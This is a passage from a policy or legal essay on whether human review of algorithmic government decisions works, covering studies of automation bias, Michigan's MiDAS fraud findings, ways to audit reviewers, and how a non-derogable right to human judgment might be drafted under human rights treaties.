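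Judges don't reliably defer to software either. *Man and machine* cites several studies in which people often overrode it. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### Following the machine when it agrees

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits one's prejudices and ignoring it when it doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in Dutch experiments published in 2023. They found it among ordinary citizens but not among civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the officials unusually careful. Neither group trusted an algorithm more than a human expert.

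In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a larger test of professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

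About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference. The professionals followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without help favoured women, while those with the discriminatory program favoured men. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

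The professionals largely ignored both programs' advice, though. Even when a program rated one applicant clearly higher, they picked that person only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Their own preferences affected their choices about as much with a program as without one. The software therefore did not amplify their prejudices, which still influenced decisions even though a human had the final say.

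This weakens the case for human review as a protection against discrimination. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's account of the same research, concludes that individual oversight is insufficient and that organisations must also monitor the results. However, the task was artificial, and the professionals never met the applicants or read anything they had written. A reviewer who can do either is more likely to notice what a program missed.

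### Child protection workers with more to go on

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of software in a US county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have minutes for each family and cannot visit them all. The trial covered 4,681 cases, and the teams could consult the software for some families and not for others. It used past child welfare records to score each child's risk of going into foster care within two years, from 1 to 20.

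When the program was available for a family, the children later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, and they did not simply pick those with the highest scores. Judging by their meeting notes, they seem to have spent less effort searching through a family's history because they had the score, and so paid more attention to what had changed and to the new allegation. They also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, who had previously faced many more investigations than other low-risk children. This last result is less certain because Black children made up only about 4 percent of the sample.

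Grimon and Mills randomised access to the program, not the involvement of social workers, so their trial shows that the program helped people decide but does not directly show that people improved on the program. Because letting the program decide alone was legally and practically impossible, they simulated its decisions and estimated that teams with the program would have done better than the program by itself. That estimate is encouraging, but it depends on assumptions about what would have happened to children if the teams had followed the simulated decisions.

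The social workers also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had information that the program did not use, they discussed each family with one another, and they had been making these decisions before they had the program. An official who has to confirm a list of fraud findings is in a much weaker position.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe it for government algorithms, in work published in 2022, and made an argument with two steps:

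1. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking these policies ask of them.
2. The policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them.

A legislature worried about a fraud detector, for example, might approve it because an official will confirm each accusation. If the official confirms nearly all of them, people face much the same false accusations as they would without review, and the agency has a better defence. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both before the agency adopted the algorithm.

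The second step of his argument has since gained some support. In the experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, participants accepted a procedure as fair even when the judge barely scrutinised the algorithm's recommendation. Governments also keep choosing human review, which Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes as quickly becoming the default answer in American policy, from the White House's national framework to new state laws.

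The first step of Green's argument looks too strong. In his 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen, which *Man and machine* summarises, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. That supports Green, since a reviewer who is less accurate than the software is a poor check on it. But the reviewers had little information of their own. The child protection trial suggests that people can add something when they have information the program lacks, and a claimant's explanation often provides such information.

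Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A reviewer who seldom changes a result might still listen to the claimant and answer for the decision. This helps only if she understands the decision well enough to check it; otherwise, making her answer for it gives the agency someone to blame.

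Green's argument shows that a state shouldn't accept human review as a substitute for testing the software, but not that it should abolish review. A law could require both review and testing. His proposal to make agencies prove that their reviewers are effective before relying on them would strengthen a right to a human decision.

### Signing what nobody can check

Vos expects the problem to grow as machines improve. In his 2024 lecture he reported a warning from Marc Clément, a French administrative judge, that governments can easily get around the ban on automated decisions. The machine does the calculations and "advises" an official, who then signs a schedule of many decisions at once. Clément thinks there will not be the time or money for a human to check each of the thousands or millions of decisions on pensions, benefits and immigration.

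Vos extends the point to courts. Suppose an AI can write a judgment in minutes, but the law still requires a human judge to decide. To check the AI's judgment properly, the judge may have to redo the work, which could take days or weeks. The parties are unlikely to want to wait or pay for that once the AI has a good record. Vos concludes that the judge "may be left with no choice" but to accept the AI's judgment.

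Clément may be too quick to assume that checking a decision takes as much work as making it. A judge can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, or that a payslip has the date the program gives. Noticing what the program left out is much harder and does require reading the evidence. His schedule of decisions probably already breaks the law, since European regulators do not count a token signature as human involvement. His practical point still holds, because an outsider can rarely tell from a signature whether anyone read the file.

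Some evidence suggests that people review a machine's decisions less carefully when the machine is better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study of recruiters that found them "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Such inattention is dangerous when mistakes are rare but serious, because reviewers have stopped looking for them, though it might be harmless if the machine made almost no mistakes.

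Vos thinks some decisions don't need a human. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), he described letting a machine decide run-of-the-mill legal questions as far quicker and cheaper, and cited a French report that recommends considering algorithms for personal injury compensation. He also said that year that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives", as New Law Journal reported. The two positions are compatible if a state openly gives routine cases to machines and spends the money it saves on judges who have time for the others, but not if the savings go elsewhere and judges sign off on every decision.

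### What happened when Michigan's staff took part

MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, made some findings alone and others with the help of staff, which allows a rough comparison. In August 2017 the state finished reviewing 62,784 cases from 2013 to 2015 in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the review reversed 85 percent of those findings, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and then referred them to an investigator. The review reversed 44 percent of those. (The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier and smaller review, which FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported.)

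The reversal rate was about half as high where staff took part. The difference may not be due to human review, because cases were not assigned to investigators at random. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. By contrast, MiDAS could automatically find people guilty of fraud because they had not answered its questionnaire. People who answer may differ from people who don't, and their answers would have given even a program more information.

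The figures also omit everyone the investigators cleared, because the state reviewed only cases that had ended in a penalty. They therefore do not show how many innocent people the investigators protected. Suppose the computer flagged 1,000 people, 850 of whom had committed no fraud. If investigators cleared 730 of the innocent people but penalised the other 120, along with the 150 who were guilty, 44 percent of their fraud findings would be wrong, even though they had protected most of the innocent. The rate would also be 44 percent if the investigators had cleared nobody and 44 percent of the people flagged were innocent.

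The review left out 4,955 other cases that had already gone through an appeal, which further complicates the comparison. If people who had dealt with an investigator were more likely to know about the penalty and to appeal it, the remaining cases would make the investigators look better than they were.

A reversal did not always mean that the original finding was wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. For example, if a woman earned $6,000 in six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging made it look as though she had earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including those when she was claiming. The US Department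 of Labor later disallowed this method, and Michigan then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often did not, so some people who had committed fraud may have had their penalties cancelled.

Human review does not correct a faulty rule when the reviewer follows it, and this limit matters more than the comparison. The agency's practice was to average wages, so an investigator who followed it would reach the same wrong result as the computer, however carefully she read the file. To protect the claimant, she would have needed to question the rule. Roughly 9,900 of the findings that Michigan later reversed had gone to an investigator first.

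Human review did eventually work in Michigan. Reviewers re-examined the cases and reversed about 44,000 findings. They had the time and authority to do so, and federal officials had rejected the worst rule. But they finished two years after the last of those findings, and the Ford School (2024) says the people affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

### Measuring whether review is effective

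A law that guarantees meaningful review needs a way to check whether reviewers are providing it. The evidence suggests several things an agency could measure.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a program that rates job interviews, whose mistakes may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time to check each one. Green made a similar point about overseers with tight schedules in a Financial Times piece noted by the Ford School (2025). An agency can record how long each file stays open, but no single minimum suits every decision, since the child protection teams did well with only minutes per family. It is more useful to compare review times with how long competent officials take to decide similar cases without the program. If the officials need 40 minutes and the reviewers average two, the reviewers are probably not considering the evidence. A long review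 time is less informative than a short one, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

**Access to evidence.** In 15 percent of the Michigan reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5 percent, it had received the necessary information after its original decision. A reviewer who sees only the program's summary would miss this information. An agency could therefore count how often reviewers open the original documents and how often they contact the person concerned.

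Extra information from the program is a poor replacement for this. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) cite research in which explanations made people more willing to accept a program's output whether or not it was correct. They also compare hiding the program's uncertain predictions from the reviewer with showing them alongside a warning. They consider the warning safer under British discrimination law, because hiding uncertain predictions could send some groups through a slower and less consistent process. It is unclear whether warnings also lead to better decisions.

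**Authority to overrule.** Formal authority is not enough if using it damages an official's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the machine not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput, and that training include cases where the machine is known to be wrong. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An auditor could check whether officials who override often get worse appraisals, and whether disagreeing with the program takes more steps than agreeing. The labelling experiment suggests that even a little extra effort discourages people from making corrections.

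The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is easy to collect but proves little by itself. If a program makes recommendations on 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, a perfect reviewer would override 2 percent of them, but so would a reviewer who missed all 200 mistakes and rejected 200 correct recommendations. A rate near zero may mean that the program is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. A high rate may mean that the program is bad, or that the reviewers distrust it or are acting on their prejudices.

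Agreement rates have the same weakness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, although agreeing with a correct recommendation isn't bias. The tumour study's method was better because experts gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could count how often the advice helped and how often it did harm. Having reviewers judge every file before seeing the AI's answer would remove most of the time saved by automation, but an agency could do it for a random sample.

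The most direct way to test human review is to insert files with known mistakes among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. The auditors should also include files that the program decided correctly, to see how many the reviewers wrongly change. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted mistakes, they probably catch between 50 and 70 percent of mistakes of that kind. The test files should be copies of closed cases, so that no claimant suffers if a reviewer misses a mistake.

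Such audits work best where everyone can agree on the right answer, as with a mistaken identity or a misread date. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without an agreed correct outcome, it is hard to show that a machine has unduly influenced someone, and gives fairness in hiring as an example. For such decisions, an agency could ask experienced officials to decide a sample without seeing the program's output and compare the results, though this would measure disagreement rather than error.

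The auditors also shouldn't all come from the agency. If Michigan's officials had designed such a test in 2014, they would probably have marked the averaged wages as correct.

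## How the right could be drafted as a floor

Audits can show whether reviewers catch mistakes, but a claimant can insist on a competent reviewer only if the law gives her a right to one. Its drafters must also decide when a government may withhold that right. Redemocratize calls human judgment a "floor right" and infers that the guarantee must be non-derogable, but this doesn't follow legally, because lawyers use the idea of a floor in at least four ways and only one is specifically about emergencies.

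### Four meanings of a floor

In the plainest sense, a floor is a minimum that states may exceed. Nearly every human right is a floor. Under Article 5 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may not cut back a right that people hold under other law on the pretext that the Covenant gives them less. Article 29 of the American Convention on Human Rights, the main human rights treaty of the Americas, contains a similar rule. If a new treaty guaranteed only human review but included such a rule, Italy, which reserves judicial decisions for human judges, could not cite the treaty as a reason to automate its courts. But a floor in this sense can still have exceptions, and states may derogate from the right to liberty, for example.

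A minimum core is the part of a social right that a state must provide straight away, even if it may fulfil the rest gradually. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights set out the idea in 1990, and its examples included essential food, primary health care and basic shelter. A drafter could include human judgment in the core of the right to social security, at least for decisions that take away someone's only income. A government would then find it harder, though perhaps not impossible, to cite a lack of money as a reason for not providing it.

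The essence of a right is the part that no limitation may destroy, however good the reason. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it expressly. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a law violates the essence of the right to judicial protection if it gives people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about themselves, so the judges did not have to weigh the benefits of such a law. If human review had a protected essence, a state could set deadlines for requesting it but could not abolish it. But treaties seldom define the essence of a right, and a government and a claimant could easily disagree about whether a two-minute review of each file destroys it.

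A non-derogable right sets a floor during emergencies because governments cannot suspend it, but they can still limit it. If the draft also protected the right's essence, a government could not abolish human review and call the abolition a limitation, though it could still impose lesser limits.

### The rights that no emergency can suspend

The three main treaties on civil and political rights differ in what they make non-derogable:

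| Right | International Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 | American Convention, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, except for deaths from lawful acts of war | Yes |
| Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No retroactive criminal punishment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Yes | No | Yes |
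| Freedom of conscience and religion | Yes | No | Yes |
| No imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract | Yes | No | No |
| Rights of the family and the child, to a name and to a nationality | No | No | Yes |
| Taking part in government | No | No | Yes |
| Court remedies essential to protect the listed rights | No | No | Yes |

None of the lists includes the rights to social security, work, education or asylum, which are the rights most directly at stake in many of the decisions that Redemocratize would reserve for people.

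Freedom from torture is an extreme case, and it makes the standard for listing a right as non-derogable look higher than it is. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) gives two reasons why a right may be on the Covenant's list. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, are peremptory norms, rules of international law that no state may set aside. Others are listed because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. The Committee's examples are freedom of religion and the ban on imprisoning people who cannot fulfil a contract.

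A right to human judgment is not a peremptory norm, since most of the laws that grant it contain broad exceptions. Its supporters would do better to compare it with the ban on imprisonment for debt. They would then have to show only that a state never needs to deny people a human decision, even in a crisis, and not that an automated decision is as terrible as torture. That claim is still demanding, and it is more plausible for some decisions than for others.

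Freedom of religion also shows how much a state can restrict a non-derogable right. Because the Covenant lets states limit worship to protect public health, a government may close places of worship during an epidemic if it can show that the closure is lawful, necessary and proportionate. According to the Committee, it must meet this test even in the most serious emergency, and it cannot avoid the test by suspending the right.

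The Committee also thinks that governments can generally handle a natural disaster, for example, by limiting rights such as freedom of movement, without derogating from them. If the same is true of the right to human judgment, a ban on derogation would remove a power that governments seldom need, and the wording of the limitation clause would matter more.

A drafter who wants a right to have no exceptions should say so in the text, because leaving out a limitation clause does not reliably make a right absolute. The omission was enough for the Covenant's ban on torture. The Committee wrote in a 1992 comment, reproduced in *General Comments and Recommendations*, that the ban's text "allows of no limitation". But Article 6 of the European Convention doesn't mention limits on access to a court either, and in *Golder v United Kingdom* (1975) the European Court held that states could impose some.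 The Court later added that these limits must not impair the very essence of the right.

### Guarantees that became protected without being listed

A government that can suspend court procedures in an emergency may be able to torture people without anyone finding out. Yet the Covenant's list of non-derogable rights does not include fair trials or judicial control of detention. In General Comment 13 (1984), the Human Rights Committee still accepted that states could depart from normal trial procedures in an emergency, provided they went no further than the situation strictly required.

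The text of the American Convention was more useful, because its list ends with the "judicial guarantees essential for the protection of such rights". The treaty does not name those guarantees. In 1986 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked whether they included habeas corpus, the procedure that lets a detained person have a judge decide whether the detention is lawful. Some governments had assumed they could suspend it, and some held detainees without outside contact for as long as 15 days.

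The court's answer, in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Habeas Corpus in Emergency Situations* (1987), is an advisory opinion known as OC-8/87. The judges unanimously held that states may not suspend habeas corpus. Their main argument was practical:

1. A state may not torture or kill detainees, even in an emergency.
2. Officials are more likely to do so if no judge can have the detainee brought before him.
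3. So a state may not suspend the procedure that brings detainees before a judge.

The second premise was based on recent history. The Commission's president told the court that effective habeas corpus could have prevented thousands of forced disappearances. The court added that even when a government has lawfully suspended the right to liberty, a judge must be able to check that each arrest complies with the emergency law. It also protected amparo, a simple and prompt court remedy for violations of fundamental rights.

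OC-8/87 defines an essential guarantee as one that ordinarily protects the listed right effectively and whose loss would endanger it. Which guarantees qualify depends on the right, because protecting a prisoner's physical integrity takes different procedures from protecting the right to a name. A guarantee counts as judicial only if it involves an independent and impartial judicial body with the power to rule on the legality of emergency measures.

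In September 1986, Uruguay asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights which guarantees were essential. The court answered in October 1987 in *Judicial Guarantees in States of Emergency* (OC-9/87). It held that states may not suspend the principles of due process where a remedy would not be a real judicial guarantee without them. A remedy that exists only on paper does not qualify, and the court's examples include cases where judges lack independence or cannot enforce their decisions, and cases of unjustified delay.

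The Human Rights Committee reached similar results in 2001 without any such phrase in the Covenant. In General Comment 29, it reasoned that procedural safeguards are inherent in the protection of the listed rights. For instance, since no state may suspend the right to life, a trial that could lead to a death sentence must meet every fair-trial requirement, even in an emergency. The Committee also argued that humanitarian law guarantees certain elements of a fair trial during armed conflict, so a lesser emergency can hardly justify removing them. It concluded that only a court may convict someone of a crime, and that detainees must always be able to challenge their detention in court.

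The Committee has since applied this approach in more detail. General Comment 32 (2007) bars courts from relying on confessions obtained by torture, even in an emergency, except as evidence that the torture took place. General Comment 35 (2014) protects the substance of the right to liberty as well as the procedure, since no emergency can justify detention that is unreasonable or unnecessary in the circumstances.

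### Whether human judgment could enter by the same route

For criminal trials, the argument is already almost complete. If only a court may convict, and a court must consist of human beings, then no emergency allows a state to replace its judges with software. The second premise is uncertain, though the treaties' wording supports it.

The case is also strong for people in detention. Habeas corpus exists partly so that a judge can see whether a prisoner is alive and unharmed. The Commission's president complained that judges had not gone in person to the places where people were said to be held. A program could examine photographs and medical reports, but the prisoner's jailers might have supplied them. A judge can order the jailers to produce the prisoner and then question him out of their hearing.

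The argument is weaker when the decision depends mainly on documents. No state may send a person to a country where she faces torture, so a procedure that identifies people at risk is essential to protecting a listed right. But the test in OC-8/87 is whether a procedure works. If a program recognised these cases as reliably as trained officials, the test would not obviously require officials. A government might still fail the test if its own immigration ministry commissioned and controlled the program, because the reviewing body must be independent. It could answer that objection by putting the courts in charge of the software.

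The 1987 opinions offer reformers only limited support. The court protected habeas corpus because of what it prevents, which is similar to the argument from errors. Redemocratize holds that a person must decide even when a machine would never make a mistake, and neither opinion supports that.

Benefits are harder still, because no listed right covers them. A claimant could argue that losing her only income endangers her life or leaves her in degrading conditions. If a court agreed, the essential guarantee would probably be a quick and effective appeal rather than a human first decision. The Human Rights Committee insists that states provide an effective remedy for violations of Covenant rights throughout an emergency, but it lets them adjust how their procedures work in practice. A government would surely describe automated first decisions as such an adjustment.

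This route therefore guarantees a human judge only when someone's life, physical safety or liberty is at stake. A wider guarantee would need a new legal text.

### Shany's relative right

Shany has proposed such a text in outline. His "right to a human decision and a human-to-human interaction" is one of seven rights in a possible international AI bill of rights. It covers decisions with significant implications, such as those on immigration status, welfare, jobs and promotions, credit and medical treatment. It leaves out trivial matters, such as the order of posts in a social media feed or who qualifies for a special offer. Following the SCHUFA judgment, he counts a recommendation as a decision if people in practice rely on it as one or are likely to follow it routinely. The right would therefore still apply where an official almost always accepts a program's advice.

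The right to interaction goes beyond decisions. It would apply where dealing with a machine could leave someone feeling powerless, humiliated or anxious. Shany's examples include interactions between patients and doctors, and between welfare recipients and welfare officers. A hospital might therefore have to provide a person to explain a diagnosis even if nobody disputes it.

Shany would still allow AI in all of these decisions. A state could comply by providing effective human oversight or an accessible appeal to a person who can genuinely reconsider the result. It would also have to tell people when AI is involved, unless the matter is trivial or the use of AI is obvious.

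The limitation clause uses the ordinary three-part test. Under this test, cost and efficiency can justify automating tax calculations and parking tickets because people reasonably expect these to be automated. If the state lets people appeal mistakes, it could set reasonable charges and procedures for appeals. Shany would assess replacing human interaction similarly, and gives vocational training and routine consumer complaints as examples.

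Reasonable expectations are a risky standard for this kind of right because, as Shany accepts, they can "emerge over time". If a government automates benefit decisions for ten years, claimants will come to expect it, and the government's own practice will have helped to justify limiting the right. A drafter could avoid this by asking whether the decision needs judgment about a person's circumstances, which does not depend on what people are used to. Under that test, a government could still automate the calculation of tax on an agreed salary, but not the decision whether a claimant lied about that salary, however common automated fraud findings became.

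Shany considers all three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR too broad for a human right. He would start from the individual's choice to opt out of automation or challenge its result before a person, and respect that choice as far as possible.

Shany's proposed right is nevertheless weaker than Article 22 in one respect, because an effective appeal can be enough to satisfy it. A later appeal does not cure a breach of Article 22. Uber might therefore have complied with Shany's right by offering drivers a human review after suspending them. His proposal would narrow the exceptions but require less of a state or company when no exception applies.

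Consent would not always be enough to justify an automated decision. Shany thinks society has an interest in keeping people closely involved in criminal cases and in life-and-death decisions in healthcare, even if the person affected would accept a decision by machine. He would also give consent little weight where an automated decision could cause serious harm, because AI systems can manipulate people into agreeing. Otherwise, with proper safeguards, he would generally respect a person's clear preference for a machine's decision.

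These two areas could serve as the essence of a right that otherwise allows exceptions. Shany does not describe them that way, and he leaves open whether the state could ever limit the right there for reasons other than consent. But a drafter could write that no law may remove human judgment from criminal verdicts or from decisions to end life-sustaining treatment. The right would then be absolute for a few decisions where the case for human judgment is strongest, while still allowing exceptions for matters such as parking tickets and tax bills.

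### Protocol, general comment or declaration

A protocol, meaning a treaty that adds to an earlier treaty, could expressly make the right non-derogable. States have done this before. Protocol No. 7 to the European Convention bans trying someone twice for the same offence in the same country and forbids derogation from that ban. An optional protocol to the Covenant also forbids derogation from the abolition of the death penalty.

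Such a protocol could take effect sooner than Protocol No. 15, which every member state had to ratify. Protocol No. 13, which abolished the death penalty in all circumstances, needed only ten ratifications and took effect in July 2003, 14 months after it opened for signature. But a protocol of this kind binds only the states that ratify it, and governments eager to automate would probably stay out.

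The experts Shany consulted broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely and that, if states did adopt one, its content would be heavily diluted. They were only slightly more hopeful about a protocol to a regional treaty. Some who had helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention recalled that its drafters had considered a detailed list of rights but dropped it as politically unrealistic.

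The Human Rights Committee could adopt a general comment without asking any state to ratify it. It used General Comment 29 to protect guarantees that the Covenant's drafters had left off the list of non-derogable rights. However, the Committee can only interpret rights that the Covenant already contains. It could plausibly interpret the right to a tribunal as requiring a human one, but it could not so easily create a right to a human caseworker, because the Covenant has no article on social security. Shany also doubts that judges and experts have the democratic legitimacy to make new law by interpretation. He warns that stretching old rights provokes a political backlash and produces "mega-rights", such as privacy, whose boundaries are hard to draw.

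Shany recommends starting with a declaration, which would not bind states but could influence how courts read existing treaties. His main precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states adopted in 1948 and developed into two binding covenants in 1966. A declaration could also set standards for companies before states settle whether human rights law binds those companies directly. For the format, he points to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, since abandoned, which followed each right with its rationale, practical expectations and examples.

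A declaration cannot by itself make a right non-derogable, because it creates no binding obligation from which a state could derogate. States that called the right to human judgment non-derogable in a declaration would only express a hope about a later treaty, or at most suggest how courts should read an existing one.

Reformers have already written declarations of this sort. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* describes a digital charter, launched in 2016 by a group of mainly German experts, that would give everyone a right to independent human review of automated decisions. In 2021 the lawyer and novelist Ferdinand von Schirach proposed new fundamental rights for the EU, including the rule that "major decisions must be taken by a human being". More than 270,000 people supported his proposal. The European institutions are not known to have responded directly to either text.

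Von Schirach's sentence also has a drafting problem. In 1984 the human rights scholar Philip Alston proposed criteria for judging new rights, one of which is that a right must be precise enough to identify who owes what to whom. The word "major" leaves that unsettled, and it is also unclear whether an official who signs a computer's list has taken the decision.

### Three model clauses

The clauses below are illustrations for comparison, and no state or organisation has proposed them. In each, "human being" means someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

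The right could be drafted as a ban on delegation, for example: "No public authority may restrict a person's liberty, impose a penalty, or grant, refuse, reduce or end a benefit or legal status unless a human being has first considered the case. No saving, shortage of resources or emergency justifies an exception."

> **Illustrative article on a non-derogable right to prompt human review.** Everyone has the right to prompt human review of any automated decision by a public authority that penalises them or gives them less than they claimed or already had. The authority must notify the person of the decision and of this right. It may not collect a penalty or stop an existing payment until the person has had a fair chance to request review and any review has ended. The law may regulate requests but may not deny review. No state may derogate from this article.

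> **Illustration of a relative right.** Everyone has the right to have a human make, or effectively review, any decision that significantly affects their rights. A state may limit this right by a law that serves a legitimate aim, including the economical use of public money, and is necessary and proportionate. Neither law nor consent may remove human judgment from a criminal trial or a decision to end life-sustaining treatment.

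Three cases show how the clauses differ. In the first, software compares a questionnaire with medical records, concludes that a woman with multiple sclerosis can work, and stops her disability benefit. In the second, a camera photographs a car parked for longer than its ticket allows, and the city's software fines the owner €40. In the third, a hospital registers a birth and software awards the parents child benefit.

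| Case | Ban on delegation | Non-derogable review | Relative right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped disability benefit | Unlawful unless an official decides first | Software may decide, but payments continue while she seeks review | Lawful with effective review; otherwise the state must justify it |
| Parking fine | Unlawful unless an official considers it first | Lawful, but the city cannot collect during a review | Lawful with effective review, and perhaps with less |
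| Automatic grant | Unlawful unless an official approves it | Lawful if the parents get everything they claimed | Lawful |

The woman's symptoms vary from week to week, and the questionnaire had no box for that. Under the ban, an official has to consider her case before the payments stop, whether or not she complains. The review clause also protects her income, but only if she learns about the decision and objects. That clause would have helped the people whom Michigan accused of fraud only if "notify" had meant more than posting a message to an account they no longer used. A drafter could require the agency to reach the claimant, or to have a person review the case if she does not reply.

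The relative right would leave more to a judge. The agency could argue that reading every file costs too much. A judge would probably reply that the agency could at least keep paying the woman until someone had heard her explanation. In an emergency, however, the state could derogate from this clause if the treaty allowed it, and she might then lose both the payments and the review.

For parking fines, the ban requires a lot of work of doubtful value. Suppose a city issues 500,000 fines a year and an official spends two minutes on each. That takes almost 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time officials, and most of the drivers admit they overstayed. Under a review clause, if 5 percent of drivers request a review and each review takes 20 minutes, the city needs about five officials. Staffing would cost half as much, and officials would spend ten times as long on each contested fine.

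Even parking appeals can be protected from derogation alongside freedom from torture, because a city never needs to deny someone an appeal. It can leave the fine uncollected until an official is free. The Human Rights Committee gave the same reason, that derogation is never necessary, for making the ban on imprisonment for debt non-derogable. This reasoning also holds for the disability benefit, since the agency can keep paying, though that costs more. It holds less well for new claims. If software refuses a first application, the applicant has no existing payment to continue and must wait for a reviewer without an income.

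As drafted, the ban makes the new parents wait for an official even though they agree with the automatic grant. Deleting the word "grant" from the ban would solve that and would match the narrower reading of Redemocratize's principle. The ban would then need a rule for partial awards, because otherwise an agency could automate most of its refusals by awarding everyone one euro. If the parents claim €300 a month and the software awards €200, it has granted one sum and refused another. The review clause treats this as an adverse decision because the parents received less than they claimed.

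The review clause should not be the only protection where the state can do irreversible harm. It does not prohibit software from ordering an arrest, and a later review cannot undo a night in a cell. A treaty could apply the ban to detention, criminal verdicts and sentences, and use the review clause for benefits and fines. The drafters would then have to decide whether the ban or the review clause should cover the removal of a child from its parents, because a court can reverse the removal long before the family recovers.

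## Whether cost or efficiency can justify automated decisions

A government that replaces officials with software can argue that automation saves public money, that the government can't afford enough officials, or that people suffer while they wait for a human decision. Redemocratize rejects all three arguments, on the ground that "efficiency in the administration of rights is not a value". But courts treat a government that wants to save money differently from one that has no money, and the harm of waiting raises a separate problem.

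### Saving public money

Canada's Supreme Court has been sceptical of governments that cut procedures to save money. In *Singh v Minister of Employment and Immigration* (1985), the federal government argued that giving every refugee claimant an oral hearing would overburden its system. Justice Bertha Wilson, writing for three of the six judges, replied that constitutional guarantees would be illusory if governments could ignore them for administrative convenience. The other three judges reached the same result under an older statute.

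The same court accepted a financial argument in *Newfoundland (Treasury Board) v NAPE* (2004). The province had agreed in 1988 to raise the pay of women in hospital jobs, whom it had underpaid compared with men. In 1991, facing a severe deficit, it passed a law that delayed the start of the raises to that year, which cancelled about C$24 million it already owed. The judges found that the law discriminated against women but upheld it. They wrote that courts should view budget arguments with strong scepticism, because there are always budget constraints, but cannot ignore a real financial crisis. On that reasoning, a government might justify automating some decisions during such a crisis, but not merely because software is cheaper than staff.

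American courts weigh cost in ordinary times too. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits until 1972, when officials who had his questionnaire and medical reports concluded that he could work. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976) and told courts to weigh three things:

- How much the person stands to lose.
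- How likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help.
- What the government's interests are, including the expense of the safeguard.

The Court added that cost alone does not settle the question. But it also noted that welfare budgets are limited, so money spent protecting ineligible people may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments to people on the edge of subsistence. In *Mathews*, it assumed that disability recipients were usually less desperate. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their house and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

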